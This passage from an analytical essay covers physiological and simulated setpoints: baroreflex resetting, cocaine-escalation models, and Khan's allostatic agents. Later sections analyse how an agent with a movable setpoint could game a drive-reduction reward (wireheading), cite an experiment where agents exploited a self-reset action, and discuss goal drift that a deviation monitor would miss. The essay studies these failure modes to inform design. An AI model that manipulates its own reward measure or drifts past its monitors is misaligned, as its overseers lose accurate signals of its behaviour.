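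On this evidence, "maintain" in the 1956 paper is probably too strong as a general description. A partly reset reflex still opposes part of the rise in blood pressure, but no longer all of it. A monitor connected only to the sheathed fibres would miss most of the change, while one connected to the unsheathed fibres would still detect some of it.

### Resetting during exercise, stress and sleep

Until about 1980, most physiologists mistakenly believed that exercise overrode the baroreflex or switched it off, because they compared pressure during exercise with the resting setpoint. Pressure, heart rate and sympathetic activity all rise together during exercise, whereas a reflex working to the resting setpoint would respond to the rise in pressure by reducing the other two. The physiologists took a large target gap for broken regulation, which is the opposite of the mistake a deviation monitor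 makes.

Neck-collar experiments showed that during dynamic exercise the reflex's whole curve moved up and to the right, by an amount that depended on how hard the person was working. Its maximum steepness did not change, so the reflex corrected disturbances as strongly as before, but around a higher pressure. In running rats, the curve for the nerves to the kidney shifted the same way and also became steeper. Rats stressed with jets of air showed a similar shift. During sleep, the curve moves down and to the left in both rats and people.

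Dampney argues that each of these shifts suits the activity. Higher pressure during exercise or stress lets more blood reach the muscles and heart, and lower pressure during sleep reduces the heart's work while the organs still get enough blood.

The shift during exercise has at least two causes. One is central command, in which the brain's signals to the muscles also affect the circulation. The other is feedback from the working muscles, whose nerve endings respond to contraction and its chemical byproducts. To separate the two, researchers vibrated a tendon while volunteers held a contraction. Vibrating the tendon of the contracting muscle reduces the central command needed for a given force, and vibrating the tendon of the opposing muscle increases it. Central command accounted for about half of the shift.

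Measuring the wrong output can hide all this. Many studies of "baroreflex sensitivity" measure only heart rate. In people with long-term high blood pressure, the reflex's control of heart rate weakens, but its control of sympathetic activity in muscle does not. Someone who measured only heart rate would conclude that the whole reflex was failing.

In both a runner and a dog with kidney disease, the reflex works normally around a raised blood pressure. The runner's setpoint rises with the demands of running and can fall again when they stop. But in the dog, the disease raises the pressure and the setpoint follows, staying high as long as the disease lasts and adding to the long-term wear that researchers call allostatic load. A single measurement of the reflex's curve can't distinguish the two cases. Researchers also need a second measurement at rest, or need to know what the animal was doing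 during the first.

### Cocaine and a setpoint that rises with use

Ahmed and Koob (1999), in *Long-lasting increase in the set point for cocaine self-administration after escalation in rats*, let two groups of rats give themselves cocaine in one-hour sessions, at 0.25 mg per injection. They then extended the sessions to six hours for one group. Intake stayed low and stable in the rats that remained on one-hour sessions but escalated in the others, which eventually took about three times as much in the first hour alone.

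After 22 sessions, Ahmed and Koob varied the dose per injection between 0.03 and 0.25 mg. Rats in both groups took more injections when each contained less, so their total intake hardly changed. They seemed to be regulating their intake to hold some effect of the drug at a particular level. Rats that simply liked injections would have taken less cocaine in total at smaller doses. The level they held was higher in the rats with a history of long sessions.

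Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) simulated that idea in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*. Yoshida and colleagues describe the simulation as an allostatic extension of homeostatic reinforcement learning. Reward is again a reduction in drive, and the regulated variable is something that cocaine raises, possibly dopamine levels in the brain's reward circuits.

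In the model, each infusion immediately raises the variable, which then declines as the body clears the drug. The infusion also raises the setpoint slightly, by an amount that depends on the dose, and that change lasts much longer. Without cocaine, the setpoint slowly falls back. The model keeps it between 100 and 200 on its scale.

The paper's main text states the setpoint rule in words. A simplified version in symbols lets the setpoint rise by $u$ for each hour of access to cocaine and fall by $v$ for each hour without it. A day with $A$ hours of access then changes the setpoint by

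$$\Delta s = uA - v(24 - A),$$

as long as it stays within its limits. The rise and the fall cancel when $A = 24v/(u+v)$. In the simulations they cancelled at about three hours, which in this version makes $u$ equal to $7v$, so each hour of access undoes seven hours of recovery.

| Daily access | Rise during access | Possible recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $7v$ | $23v$ | Full recovery each day |
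| 3 hours | $21v$ | $21v$ | No change |
| 6 hours | $42v$ | $18v$ | Up by $24v$ a day |
| 12 hours | $84v$ | $12v$ | Up by $72v$ a day |

The constant rates leave out a complication. An agent with a higher setpoint takes more cocaine, which should raise the setpoint faster still.

The critical duration accounts for a surprising result in real rats. Experiments had found that intake did not escalate at all when sessions were shorter than a minimum length, rather than escalating proportionally less. Above that length, longer sessions made intake escalate faster.

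The model also makes a prediction that Keramati and colleagues had not yet tested: three hours of access a day should hold a rat at whatever level it has already reached. A rat new to cocaine would not escalate, and a rat that had escalated on six-hour sessions would not recover. Two rats on the same schedule would then defend different levels indefinitely because of their earlier access.

Recovery is slow. When researchers cut cocaine access from six hours a day to one for rats whose use had escalated, the rats' infusion rate declined gradually. It declined faster when the researchers made access even less frequent. In the simulation, five weeks of restricted access did not bring the setpoint all the way back down.

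### Regular infusions around a rising level

Once the simulated agent has reached its setpoint, it takes cocaine at regular intervals. Suppose one infusion raises the internal variable by 20. If the agent is 5 below its setpoint, an infusion would leave it 15 above, which is farther away. An infusion brings it closer only when it is more than 10 below, which is half a dose. With a setpoint of 100, it therefore waits until the variable falls to 90, then infuses and goes up to 110. With a setpoint of 200, it cycles between 190 and 210.

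The body clears a fixed fraction of the drug in a given time, so more disappears per minute when there is more of it. If $K$ is the rise from one infusion and $t_{1/2}$ is the time in which the level halves, the interval between infusions is

$$T = t_{1/2}\,\log_2\frac{s + K/2}{s - K/2}.$$

The following comparison of the two agents ignores the few seconds each infusion takes to act and any cocaine the body clears during the opening burst.

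| | Before escalation | After escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | 100 | 200 |
| Deficit at the start of a session | 100 | 200 |
| Infusions needed to reach the setpoint | 5 | 10 |
| Error after that | Between −10 and 10 | Between −10 and 10 |
| Time between infusions, in half-lives | 0.29 | 0.14 |

During the steady phase, the errors cover the same range before and after escalation. A monitor with a threshold of 15 would not trigger in either case, although the second agent is holding twice the level of drug effect and using twice as much cocaine. The escalation does show in the intervals, because the same cycle runs twice as fast. The setpoint can at most double, so by this arithmetic intake can at most double too, which is less than the threefold difference in the rats' first hour.

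An observer who knew the half-life could therefore work backwards from behaviour to the defended level. Tsibulsky and Norman, in *A program for the design and analysis of drug self-administration studies*, use a formula of this type. In their model the rat takes another dose whenever the drug falls to a fixed "satiety threshold", $D_{ST}$, so a dose of $D_U$ lasts for

$$T = \frac{t_{1/2}}{0.693}\,\ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{D_U}{D_{ST}}\Big).$$

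They calculated a threshold of about 2.0 mg per kilogram of body weight for ordinary laboratory rats. At that threshold, a dose of 0.5 mg/kg would last about a third of a half-life. If the threshold doubled, the same dose would last about a sixth of a half-life.

The two formulas differ in where they place the setpoint. Tsibulsky and Norman treat the critical level as a floor that is the same for every dose. Keramati and colleagues put the setpoint in the middle of the cycle, so a rat on large doses lets its cocaine level fall further before pressing again.

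Measuring the drug in the brain just before each press would show directly whether the setpoint is a floor, but it is easier to shrink the dose without warning. Say the setpoint is 100 and the infusion drops from 40 to 5. The rat, expecting 40, waits until the level has fallen to 80. It gets 5, which leaves it 15 short, so it presses as fast as it can until it has caught up, then settles into a steady rhythm suited to the small dose. If the setpoint were a floor, there would be no shortfall to make up, and the rat would simply switch to a faster rhythm.

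Keramati and colleagues ran this test on 21 rats, with 1 mg of cocaine per injection in the first hour of a session and 0.125 mg in the second. The first two intervals between injections after the dose dropped were significantly shorter than the later, steady intervals, as their model predicted. This is good evidence against a floor, although animals may respond in a burst whenever an expected reward shrinks. The experiment concerns how rats regulate around a setpoint and doesn't test whether the setpoint rises with use.

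A second test drew on 17 rats from an earlier experiment. A rat with a high setpoint should start working for cocaine at a lower dose, because its deficit is bigger, so even a small infusion is worth the effort. It should also reach a higher maximum rate of infusion, to make up for faster clearance. The model therefore predicts that rats that start working at lower doses will reach higher maximum rates, and the data showed this correlation.

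### The deficit at the start of each session

The change in the setpoint is visible only outside the steady phase. At the start of a session, the simulated agent has no cocaine in its body, so the internal variable is zero and the error equals the setpoint, which is 100 before escalation and up to 200 afterward. Like the rats, the agent begins with a burst of infusions, known as loading, and the burst is larger after escalation.

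Here the shift in setpoint is detectable because the agent cannot keep its state close to the new setpoint. Unlike the animal's energy in the earlier sections, which could follow its setpoint down, the drug effect can follow its setpoint up only while the lever works. For the other eighteen hours, the drug effect stays far below the setpoint, and a deviation monitor should detect such a large and lasting deficit.

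However, the alarm would already be sounding before the agent's first infusion, when its setpoint is 100 and its internal variable is zero. The model requires this initial deficit because without it, cocaine would bring the agent no closer to its setpoint and would have no value. With a threshold of 15, the monitor would raise the same alarm for an animal that had never taken cocaine and for one that had escalated its use, and only the size of the error would distinguish them.

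Most laboratory rats will learn to take cocaine if the dose is high enough, so the model implies that most of them start out with a deficit. Keramati and colleagues suggest that bare cages may cause it, citing the 1981 Rat Park experiment, in which rats that lived together in a large, varied enclosure drank much less morphine than rats that lived alone in standard cages. But they concede that there is no objective measure of the deficit apart from the drug-taking itself. This is the model's weakest point, because it makes the argument circular when the deficit is used to explain the drug-taking. The dose-reduction test helps because the model predicts a pattern there that drug-taking alone would not imply.

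A rat that stops pressing the lever may still have a raised setpoint. In one experiment, researchers gave rats 32 six-hour sessions with cocaine, then ten days in which the lever did nothing. Each day they also injected the rats with a little cocaine, which at first set off bursts of pressing. By the tenth day the bursts had largely disappeared. The simulated agent stopped pressing too, because it had learned that the lever no longer worked, but its setpoint was still well above the starting level. The model predicts that if the lever began working again, the rats would return to their escalated intake within one six-hour session.

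Punishment can hide a raised setpoint in a similar way. When each infusion came with an electric shock, rats from one-hour and six-hour sessions both cut back sharply within 45 minutes. After the shocks stopped, the six-hour rats quickly returned to their old rate, while the one-hour rats remained suppressed for at least three more sessions. In the model, the agent with the high setpoint has a deficit just large enough to make it try the lever occasionally and discover that the shocks have ended, while many agents with the lower setpoint never try.

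The escalation is well established, but some experiments with long sessions found no increase in intake. Keramati and colleagues judge these to be a small minority of the published cases. They also note that another sign of long access, a stronger return to drug-seeking after a small dose, can appear in rats that had only short sessions but had to press many times for each infusion. Comparable measurements in people are scarce.

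### Addiction as an allostatic state

The idea that drug use shifts the brain's setpoint for reward is older than this model. In *Drug Abuse* (1997), Koob and Le Moal described addiction as a spiral in which the brain's reward systems become increasingly dysregulated. In 2001 they connected the spiral with allostasis. In their account, the brain keeps its reward system apparently stable by adapting to the drug, and each adaptation leaves the system further from its normal operating level. They called the result an allostatic state.

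Their account builds on the theory of opponent processes. A drug produces a pleasant response, $a$, and the brain then produces an opposing one, $b$, that starts later and lasts longer. Mood at any time is $a - b$. *Cognitive neurodynamics of affective disorders* (2026) reproduces the pattern mathematically by giving $b$ a fast part, which resembles short-term withdrawal, and a slow part. If the next dose comes before the slow part has faded, the new response adds to what remains of the old one. If each dose adds 1 to the slow part and 90% of the total remains at the next dose, the slow part builds up over many doses to $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$, and mood between doses falls as it grows.

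The two theories seem to describe opposite changes. In Keramati's, the setpoint rises while the drug-free state stays where it was, but in Koob and Le Moal's, the drug-free state sinks below normal. *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis* describes a third model, whose "reward set point" falls during periods of harmful drug use and rises during healthy ones. All three are meant to explain why a user needs more of the drug over time. *The traps of adaptation* (2023) groups Koob and Le Moal's theory with Keramati's as theories in which an altered setpoint causes both tolerance and withdrawal.

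The disagreement is hard to resolve from behaviour because drive depends only on the difference between the setpoint and the state. Raising the setpoint by 50 and lowering the drug-free state by 50 both increase the deficit by 50, so they increase the motivation to take the drug equally. Researchers would have to measure the state itself to tell the two apart.

Measurements support different explanations depending on which variable the brain is assumed to regulate. If it is dopamine, the evidence favours a raised setpoint. After escalation, rats keep their dopamine considerably higher while taking cocaine, and researchers have not found that their drug-free dopamine drops. But Keramati and colleagues think the brain more probably regulates dopamine's effect on certain neurons in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward circuit. The drug-free activity of neurons in that region does fall after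 escalation, though nobody has yet shown that it falls in those particular neurons. If it does, rats might be raising their dopamine to bring the neurons back to an unchanged target, which is closer to Koob and Le Moal's account.

### Whether bodies have setpoints to read

All of this assumes that a setpoint exists. Some physiologists think the word describes how a body behaves and doesn't name anything inside it. A variable can hold steady because several processes happen to balance at that level, without the body comparing it to a stored target.

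Body weight gives a simple example. Suppose a man eats 2,400 kilocalories a day and burns 32 for every kilogram he weighs. At 75 kg he burns exactly what he eats. If illness brings him down to 70 kg, he burns less than he eats and regains the weight; if he goes up to 80 kg, he burns more and loses it. He seems to be defending a setpoint of 75 kg, but the number appears nowhere in his body. In general, if a quantity gains $q$ a day and loses a fraction $\lambda$ of itself,

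$$x' = q - \lambda x = \lambda\Big(\frac{q}{\lambda} - x\Big).$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the equation for the animal that corrects its error at rate $k$, with $\lambda$ in place of $k$ and the balance point $q/\lambda$ in place of the setpoint. Recovery from a disturbance therefore looks the same in both. If the man begins to eat 2,080 kilocalories a day, his balance point moves to 65 kg, just as if his setpoint had been changed.

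The man eats the same amount throughout and makes no effort to get back to 75 kg, whereas the baroreflex actively corrects blood pressure by sharply changing sympathetic activity as soon as the pressure changes. But this doesn't require a stored target. The pressure settles where the reflex curve crosses the curve for the response of the heart and arteries, and a change in either curve moves that level.

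A change in the sensors would also shift the pressure that the brain maintains. If the nerve endings in the artery wall respond to 130 mmHg as they once did to 100, the brain can keep regulating towards the same firing rate while the pressure stays 30 mmHg too high. The setpoint would then appear to have moved to someone measuring the pressure, but not to someone measuring the firing rate. In Jones's animals, the aortic fibres had reset, so part of the shift was in the sensors, whereas the shift during sleep comes from the brain. In Dampney's model, incoming signals can reset the reflex at any of four relays in the brain between the sensors and the sympathetic nerves.

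In their review, Ramsay and Woods argue that changes in a regulated variable's value are a poor guide to what kind of regulation is at work. They recommend studying the several control loops that act on the variable, how active each one is and how they relate to one another.

There may therefore be no single quantity to read as the setpoint. Researchers can still estimate the level a body defends by disturbing that level and seeing where it settles, or by measuring how hard the body works to defend it. But the estimate depends on a model of everything else in the loop. If a rat that took 0.5 mg/kg of cocaine every third of a half-life began to take it almost twice as often, then under Tsibulsky and Norman's formula its threshold would seem to have doubled. But the rat would press at nearly the same new rate with an unchanged threshold if its body had started to clear cocaine twice as fast.

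## Simulated agents that adjust their own setpoints

In a computer simulation, the setpoint is a number in the program, so researchers can read it directly instead of inferring it from lever presses. They can also write a rule that changes the number while the agent runs and check whether the agent does better than one with a fixed setpoint. Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, did this with small groups of simulated animals. The baseline setpoint of the example animal in the earlier sections is taken from these simulated animals.

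### A setpoint that falls under stress

Each of Khan's agents needs energy and company. It tracks both on scales from 0 to 1, with setpoints that start at 0.7 for energy and 0.8 for company. The agent's urge to eat is its energy shortfall multiplied by one plus the availability of food around it. It calculates its urge to touch another agent in the same way, and acts on whichever urge is stronger. A meal adds 0.25 to its energy.

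The agent also has a stress signal, $C$, which Khan modelled on the hormone cortisol. It ranges from 0 to 1 and changes at each step by

$$C' = 0.005\,(\bar{E} - \bar{S}),$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the average error across the two needs and $\bar{S}$ is the average amount of food and company in view. Stress therefore rises when the agent's needs outweigh what it can see to meet them.

In some of the agents, this signal moves the energy setpoint:

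$$s' = -2C' + 0.001\,(0.7 - s).$$

When stress changes, the setpoint moves twice as far in the opposite direction. The formula's only other term pulls it weakly back to 0.7. The simulation keeps the setpoint between 0.5 and 1.0.

If $C$ rises quickly by 0.1, the setpoint drops from 0.7 to its floor of 0.5 before the pull has time to act. If the agent's energy is 0.5, its error is now zero, although its energy is 0.2 below the original setpoint. It has no urge to eat even with food beside it, because the food in view only multiplies the shortfall, which is zero.

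If $C$ then holds steady, the setpoint takes about 693 steps to climb halfway back, to 0.6, and reaches about 0.67 after 2,000 steps. The setpoint recovers even if stress stays high, because the rule depends only on changes in stress. An agent that has been at maximum stress for a very long time has the same setpoint as one that has never been stressed.

An agent that is 0.2 short of both energy and company, with neither in view, gains only about 0.001 of stress a step. Attacks raise stress much faster. Stressed agents sometimes attack lower-ranked ones, which raises the victim's stress $C$ by 0.3 times the intensity of the attack. An attack of intensity one third is enough to lower the victim's setpoint from 0.7 to 0.5, which can take away its appetite.

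The slower route is the yielding setpoint from the earlier model. Suppose an agent has all the company it needs but can see neither food nor other agents. Its average error is then half its energy error, and the rule becomes

$$s' = -0.005\,(s - x) + 0.001\,(0.7 - s).$$

This setpoint moves toward the agent's current state at a rate of 0.005 and back toward its baseline at a rate of 0.001. If the agent's energy stayed at 0.5, the setpoint would settle at about 0.53. The stress signal would then almost stop rising, because the error that feeds it would have shrunk from 0.2 to 0.03.

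### Longer lives, measured against a moving setpoint

Khan compared three kinds of agent. Homeostatic agents have fixed setpoints, while allostatic agents adjust their energy setpoint by the rule above. Social allostatic agents adjust it too, and they have a signal, modelled on the hormone oxytocin, that rises when they groom each other. This signal makes them slower to become aggressive under stress and less affected by differences in rank.

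Each run put six agents of one kind into a world for 30,000 steps. The static world always held four items of food. In the seasonal world, the supply fell from four items to one and rose again, changing by one item every 2,000 steps. In the extreme world, the supply jumped between four items and one every 2,000 steps. Khan ran each of the nine combinations of agent kind and world 24 times.

Allostatic agents lived about 13% longer than homeostatic ones, and social allostatic agents about 29% longer. The advantage grew as the food supply became more variable. The interval around the 13% runs from 0.3% to 26%, so a movable energy setpoint by itself could lengthen life very little. The social agents' gain of about 19% over the allostatic ones is more certain, but the signal responsible for it acts on aggression and rank and affects the energy setpoint only indirectly.

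Khan suggests that a falling setpoint could help in hard times by making the agents need less food. The rule also implies a benefit in good times. When food comes into view, stress falls and the setpoint rises. A fall of 0.1 in $C$ takes the setpoint from 0.7 to 0.9, so the agent keeps eating for longer and enters the next shortage with a larger reserve. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

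Khan also measured stability, using the average distance of the agents' internal variables from their setpoints. Social allostatic agents were significantly more stable than homeostatic ones. Allostatic agents fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. This evidence is weaker than the survival evidence because the reported statistics imply 27 data points instead of 216.

A deeper problem with the stability measure is that the setpoint it uses can move. At an energy level of 0.5, a homeostatic agent is 0.2 from its setpoint, but an allostatic agent whose setpoint has fallen to 0.5 gets a perfect score. A better score can therefore mean that the agent has more energy or a lower setpoint.

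Survival avoids this problem because Khan counts an agent as alive while its energy is above zero, regardless of its setpoint. The agents with movable setpoints lived longer, so the adjustments probably helped them, whatever the stability scores mean.

Khan reports the energy setpoint's entropy, which measures how widely its values spread over a window of 1,000 steps. In the extreme world, the entropy of the allostatic agents' setpoints fell from 4.4 bits in the first 5,000 steps to 2.3 bits later. Khan concludes that the agents had found stable settings that suited their environment. But entropy doesn't measure where the values lie. A setpoint stuck at its floor of 0.5 would have an entropy of zero, and so would one that never left 0.7.

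Khan also reports an average stress threshold of 0.449 for the social agents in the extreme world, which is hard to reconcile with the model. These agents become stressed when $C$ passes the threshold, and the printed formula sets it at 0.5 plus a positive amount. Perhaps the average counted dead agents as zeros. If their setpoints also stayed in the data, they could explain some of the fall in entropy.

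### A setpoint that rises

*Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (Khan and Lowe, 2024), an earlier simulation study, found a larger gain in survival for a single agent whose setpoint went up. Active inference is a theory in which an agent predicts what it will sense and acts to bring about the sensations it prefers. This agent prefers not to feel a "tummy rumble", a signal that comes on whenever its energy is below the setpoint and is the same however far below it is.

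The agent again needs energy and company. Both setpoints start at 0.7, and both variables lose 0.03 a step. At each step there is a 20% chance that food appears, and a meal adds 0.4. Khan and Lowe ran four versions of the agent ten times each, for up to 300 steps:

| Model | Energy setpoint | Does it learn? | Time alive | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fixed at 0.70 | No | 41% | 49% |
| B | Fixed at 0.70 | Yes | 68% | 75% |
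| C | Rose from 0.70 to 0.81 | No | 89% | 96% |
| D | Rose from 0.70 to 0.76 | Yes | 96% | 81% |

"Learning" here means updating the agent's beliefs about how its actions change its motivation. "Comfort" measures how well the agent kept its needs at their setpoints, including any setpoint that had moved.

Making the setpoint movable more than doubled survival in the agents that did not learn. As in the later study, survival does not depend on the setpoint, so this is a real benefit. The 96% comfort score is harder to interpret, because it covers both needs and uses the raised energy setpoint. For energy alone, model C averaged 82% of its setpoint and model A averaged 69%. Multiplying these averages by the setpoints gives a rough idea of how much energy the agents actually had:

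| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Energy | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Internal error | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Target gap | 0.22 | 0.04 |

Model C was only a little better off than model A when measured against its own setpoint, but much better off when measured against the original target. A moving setpoint can therefore make an agent look worse than it is, as well as better, depending on which way the setpoint has moved. A deviation monitor with a threshold of 0.1 would probably raise an alarm for model C even though its energy was close to the level its designers first chose.

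A higher setpoint helps because the agent starts looking for food sooner. Energy takes between three and four steps to fall from 0.81 to 0.70. If the agent tried to eat at each of those steps, with a 20% chance of food each time, the extra attempts would cut its risk of running out of energy before its next meal by more than half.

But this would also be true of a setpoint fixed at 0.81, which Khan and Lowe did not test. In their experiments, an agent whose setpoint rose did better than one whose setpoint stayed at 0.7, but the results don't show how much of the gain came from the ability to adjust the setpoint. The 2025 study has the same gap, since all of its fixed energy setpoints were 0.7.

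Neither simulation penalizes the agent for adjusting itself, although prolonged stress wears down living bodies. Khan and Lowe allow for this informally by counting higher average cortisol as a disadvantage. They therefore prefer model C to model D, which survived slightly longer but had considerably more cortisol.

### How fluctuation could move a setpoint

It is not clear why the setpoint rose in the 2024 simulation. The printed rule divides it at each step by one plus the change in cortisol:

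$$s_t = \frac{s_{t-1}}{1 + (C_t - C_{t-1})}.$$

Under this rule, a rise of 0.1 in cortisol lowers a setpoint of 0.7 to about 0.64. Khan and Lowe describe the reverse, with an early rise in cortisol raising the setpoint and keeping the agent's energy high, and the setpoint coming down later as cortisol fell.

The simplest explanation is that the formula has the wrong sign. But the printed rule could also raise the setpoint if cortisol kept fluctuating. Suppose cortisol rises by 0.1 at one step and falls by 0.1 at the next, ending where it started. The setpoint does not return to where it was:

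$$\frac{0.7}{1.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.7}{0.99} \approx 0.707.$$

Dividing by 1.1 removes about 9% of the setpoint, while dividing by 0.9 adds about 11% to what is left. Each pair of changes, in either order, therefore raises the setpoint by about 1%. Fifteen such pairs, or 30 steps, would raise it from 0.70 to slightly above 0.81.

Smaller fluctuations have a much weaker effect, because the rise from each pair is roughly the square of the change. Changes of 0.03 raise the setpoint by only 0.09% a pair. Even so, a 300-step run could produce the whole reported rise if cortisol went up or down by a little over 0.03 at every step. The changes would have to be larger if cortisol also rose overall, because fluctuation would then have to make up for the resulting drop in the setpoint. For example, a smooth rise of 0.3 would lower the setpoint to about 0.52.

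This is a calculation from the printed formula, and Khan and Lowe do not report such an effect. It is only a possible explanation of their result, and the printed equations may not match the program. The cortisol equation adds a term for the agent's uncertainty at every step. That term is never negative, so cortisol should keep climbing for as long as the agent is unsure what to do. But the reported averages for model C stay at about 0.3, which suggests that the program limits cortisol in a way the equation leaves out.

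The arithmetic matters beyond this one paper because it describes a drift that nobody would intend. The setpoint moves even though stress returns to its starting level and the agent suffers no lasting shortage. Changing the rule to match the paper's prose, by multiplying by one plus the change in cortisol, would only reverse the direction of the drift, so the same pair of changes would lower the setpoint by 1%.

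If an agent's setpoint drifted above 1, the agent would always be hungry, because energy cannot go above 1. A deviation monitor would detect the error if it was large enough. A downward drift could go undetected, because the agent's energy can fall to match the setpoint.

Khan's 2025 rule avoids most of this problem. It adds and subtracts instead of dividing, so a rise and an equal fall in stress cancel out. It also has a pull toward the baseline and fixed limits, both of which the printed 2024 rule lacks.

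However, the limits can also cause a shift. Suppose stress rises quickly by 0.2 and then falls by 0.2. The rise should lower the setpoint by 0.4, but the setpoint stops at its floor of 0.5. If the program discards the rest of the decrease, the recovery then raises the setpoint by the full 0.4, to 0.9. A brief spike in stress would therefore leave the agent with a bigger appetite than before, and half of the increase would remain after 693 steps. Repeated spikes of the same size would not raise the setpoint further, since each would take it from 0.9 to 0.5 and back.

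### Would an agent be rewarded for moving its setpoint?

Neither simulation trains its agents to reduce their drives. Khan's agents choose actions by a fixed formula, and Khan and Lowe's agent acts to bring about the signals it prefers. But a designer could give an agent a movable setpoint and train it with homeostatic reinforcement learning, which rewards a fall in drive. The agent might then earn reward by moving its setpoint towards its state.

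Whether it would depends on how the designer calculates the reward. With a single need, the simplest method compares the drive before and after each step, using the setpoint at each time:

$$r_t = |s_t - x_t| - |s_{t+1} - x_{t+1}|.$$

If the agent's energy stays at 0.5 while its setpoint falls from 0.7 to 0.5, this formula gives a reward of 0.2, the same as for a meal that raised its energy to 0.7.

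In Khan's world, this could make being attacked more rewarding in the short run than eating. A meal adds 0.25, which would take the agent's energy from 0.5 to 0.75, slightly past its setpoint of 0.7, and give a reward of 0.15. An attack of intensity one third would lower the setpoint to 0.5 and give a reward of 0.2. The setpoint would later drift back towards 0.7, and the agent would lose that reward unless it ate in the meantime.

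The total reward would still have a ceiling however the setpoint moved, because the earlier proof that an agent cannot earn more than its starting drive requires only that drive is never negative. But maximising reward would no longer guarantee the outcome the designer wanted. Yoshida and colleagues state that collecting reward is equivalent to minimising deviation from a setpoint that is optimal for the organism. When the setpoint can move, the agent minimises its distance from the current setpoint, which may no longer be a good one.

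A designer could instead hold the setpoint still within each comparison:

$$r_t = |s_t - x_t| - |s_t - x_{t+1}|.$$

Moving the setpoint now earns no reward by itself, but the ceiling on total reward also disappears. Suppose the agent has 0.5 of energy and a setpoint of 0.7. It eats 0.2 and earns 0.2. The setpoint then falls to 0.5, and the agent earns another 0.2 as it burns off the meal, because its energy is now approaching the new setpoint. When the setpoint returns to 0.7, the agent can start again. Each cycle yields 0.4, and nothing limits the number of cycles.

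Measuring drive from the original target would remove both loopholes, but it would also give the agent a reason to work against its own setpoint whenever the setpoint moved. That would undo much of the benefit of allostasis.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as manipulating the measurement of reward instead of pursuing what the reward is meant to encourage. Its remedy is to build agents that do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them. An agent that can move its own setpoint fails this condition if its reward depends on the setpoint.

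Metoyer's experiment with the reset action suggests how much this could matter, but only by analogy, because the reset changed the needs that the reward function takes as input, whereas moving a setpoint changes the function itself. In one configuration, agents learned the task in 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone, in all 20 when they were also rewarded for meeting their needs, and in only 1 when they could reset those needs themselves.

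An ideal agent gained very little from the reset. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy gained at most 0.048 by using it and still reached the goal. A penalty of 0.01 per use, too small to deter an ideal agent, restored success in only 3 of 20 runs. Whether a movable setpoint would disrupt learning in the same way is untested.

### Other designs with adaptive drives

In *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, stress makes the agent learn faster but leaves its setpoint fixed. Khan and Lowe's model D instead slows learning as cortisol rises. It prioritizes survival by raising the energy setpoint early on, and leaves most of the learning for later. The two designs respond differently to the same kind of signal, so it isn't obvious in advance what an agent should change under stress.

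*A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry et al., 2025) uses a shifting setpoint to limit how often an AI agent repeats a behaviour. Hormesis is a pattern in which a small dose does good and a large one does harm. The model treats each repetition as a dose that triggers, in the people it affects, the same opponent processes as in Koob and Le Moal's account of addiction. If the repetitions come too quickly, the unpleasant responses accumulate and lower their mood setpoint. The agent consults this model before acting and stops when more repetition would do more harm than good.

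One example is an office of ten people who need about one paperclip an hour. In simulations, the benefit is greatest at 0.015 paperclips a minute and disappears at about 0.025. When the office needs a single batch, the best number is 5 paperclips and the limit is 12.

An addicted person takes another dose to relieve the low mood, whereas Henry's agent adds up the effects over time and finds that another dose would make the total worse. This limits the agent's dosing only as long as it keeps using the long-run total.

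The approach also depends on the model's parameters staying where people set them. Henry and colleagues propose an explicit library of parameters for each behaviour that people could inspect and plot. People would supply only the first entries, and the agent would add entries for new behaviours by estimating their parameters from similar known ones. Raising a single parameter weakens the unpleasant response and increases the limit on repetition, and some combinations of parameters produce no limit at all. An agent working from a faulty entry could stay within its calculated limit while doing harm. Henry and colleagues warn that designers would have to secure the reward model against tampering. They have simulated the curves but have not trained an agent to follow them.

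An agent can also pursue something without any stored setpoint. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) put a simulated body in a virtual Petri dish with two sources, one of which served as food. A controller with 20 parameters steered the body until its clock ran out, and a mutated copy of a randomly chosen surviving controller then replaced it. The controllers had no instruction to seek food and received no reward for finding it, but the clock ran 20 times more slowly near food, so controllers that stayed there left more copies.

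Selection still produced food-seeking. In a world where the controllers needed their sensors, they kept the body near food 68% to 86% of the time, while a constant push that didn't use the sensors did so at most 41% of the time. In an easier world, selection produced a steady backward push that happened to hold the body just inside the feeding area. Shkolnikov had built a sensing controller that did better, but selection did not produce that strategy.

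Shkolnikov then switched the food to the other source. Populations that could keep changing spent 54% to 80% of their time near the new food, compared with 17% to 43% for populations that could not. The controllers had begun steering towards a different source, although nobody had given them a new objective. This was a success if the designer wanted the body near food, but would have been goal drift if the designer wanted it near the original source. A deviation monitor could not be used on these controllers, let alone distinguish the two cases, because they have no setpoint from which to calculate an error.

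The experiment included only three independent runs of each condition and provides little evidence about larger agents. Shkolnikov proposes pairing an adaptive drive with a language model that would work out how to act on it, but has not built such a system. He argues that a separate drive would be easier to monitor than control spread across prompts, schedules and stored memories, and that the agent's permissions and hard limits should stay outside the part that adapts.

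Khan's simulation is a small example of both recommendations. Its energy setpoint is a single number that an observer can read at any step, and stress cannot push it below 0.5 because the rule that moves the setpoint cannot change that minimum.

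## Needs met in advance and changes absorbed by compensation

Suppose an observer reads an agent's setpoint at every step, as Khan could, and finds that it stays at 0.7 and that the internal error is zero. The observer knows how much energy the agent has, but not what the agent does to maintain it. The agent may be acting on a forecast to prevent shortfalls, or a slower process may have changed its body so that it carries a heavier burden without visible strain.

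### The error that a forecast leaves

Let the simulated animal burn an amount $d$ of energy at each step. It still corrects a fraction $k$ of its error, but it now also eats an amount $f$ in advance, which is its forecast of what it will burn. Its energy changes by

$$x' = k(s - x) + f - d.$$

The energy stops changing when the correction supplies exactly what the forecast missed, which means $ke = d - f$. The steady error is therefore

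$$e = \frac{d - f}{k}.$$

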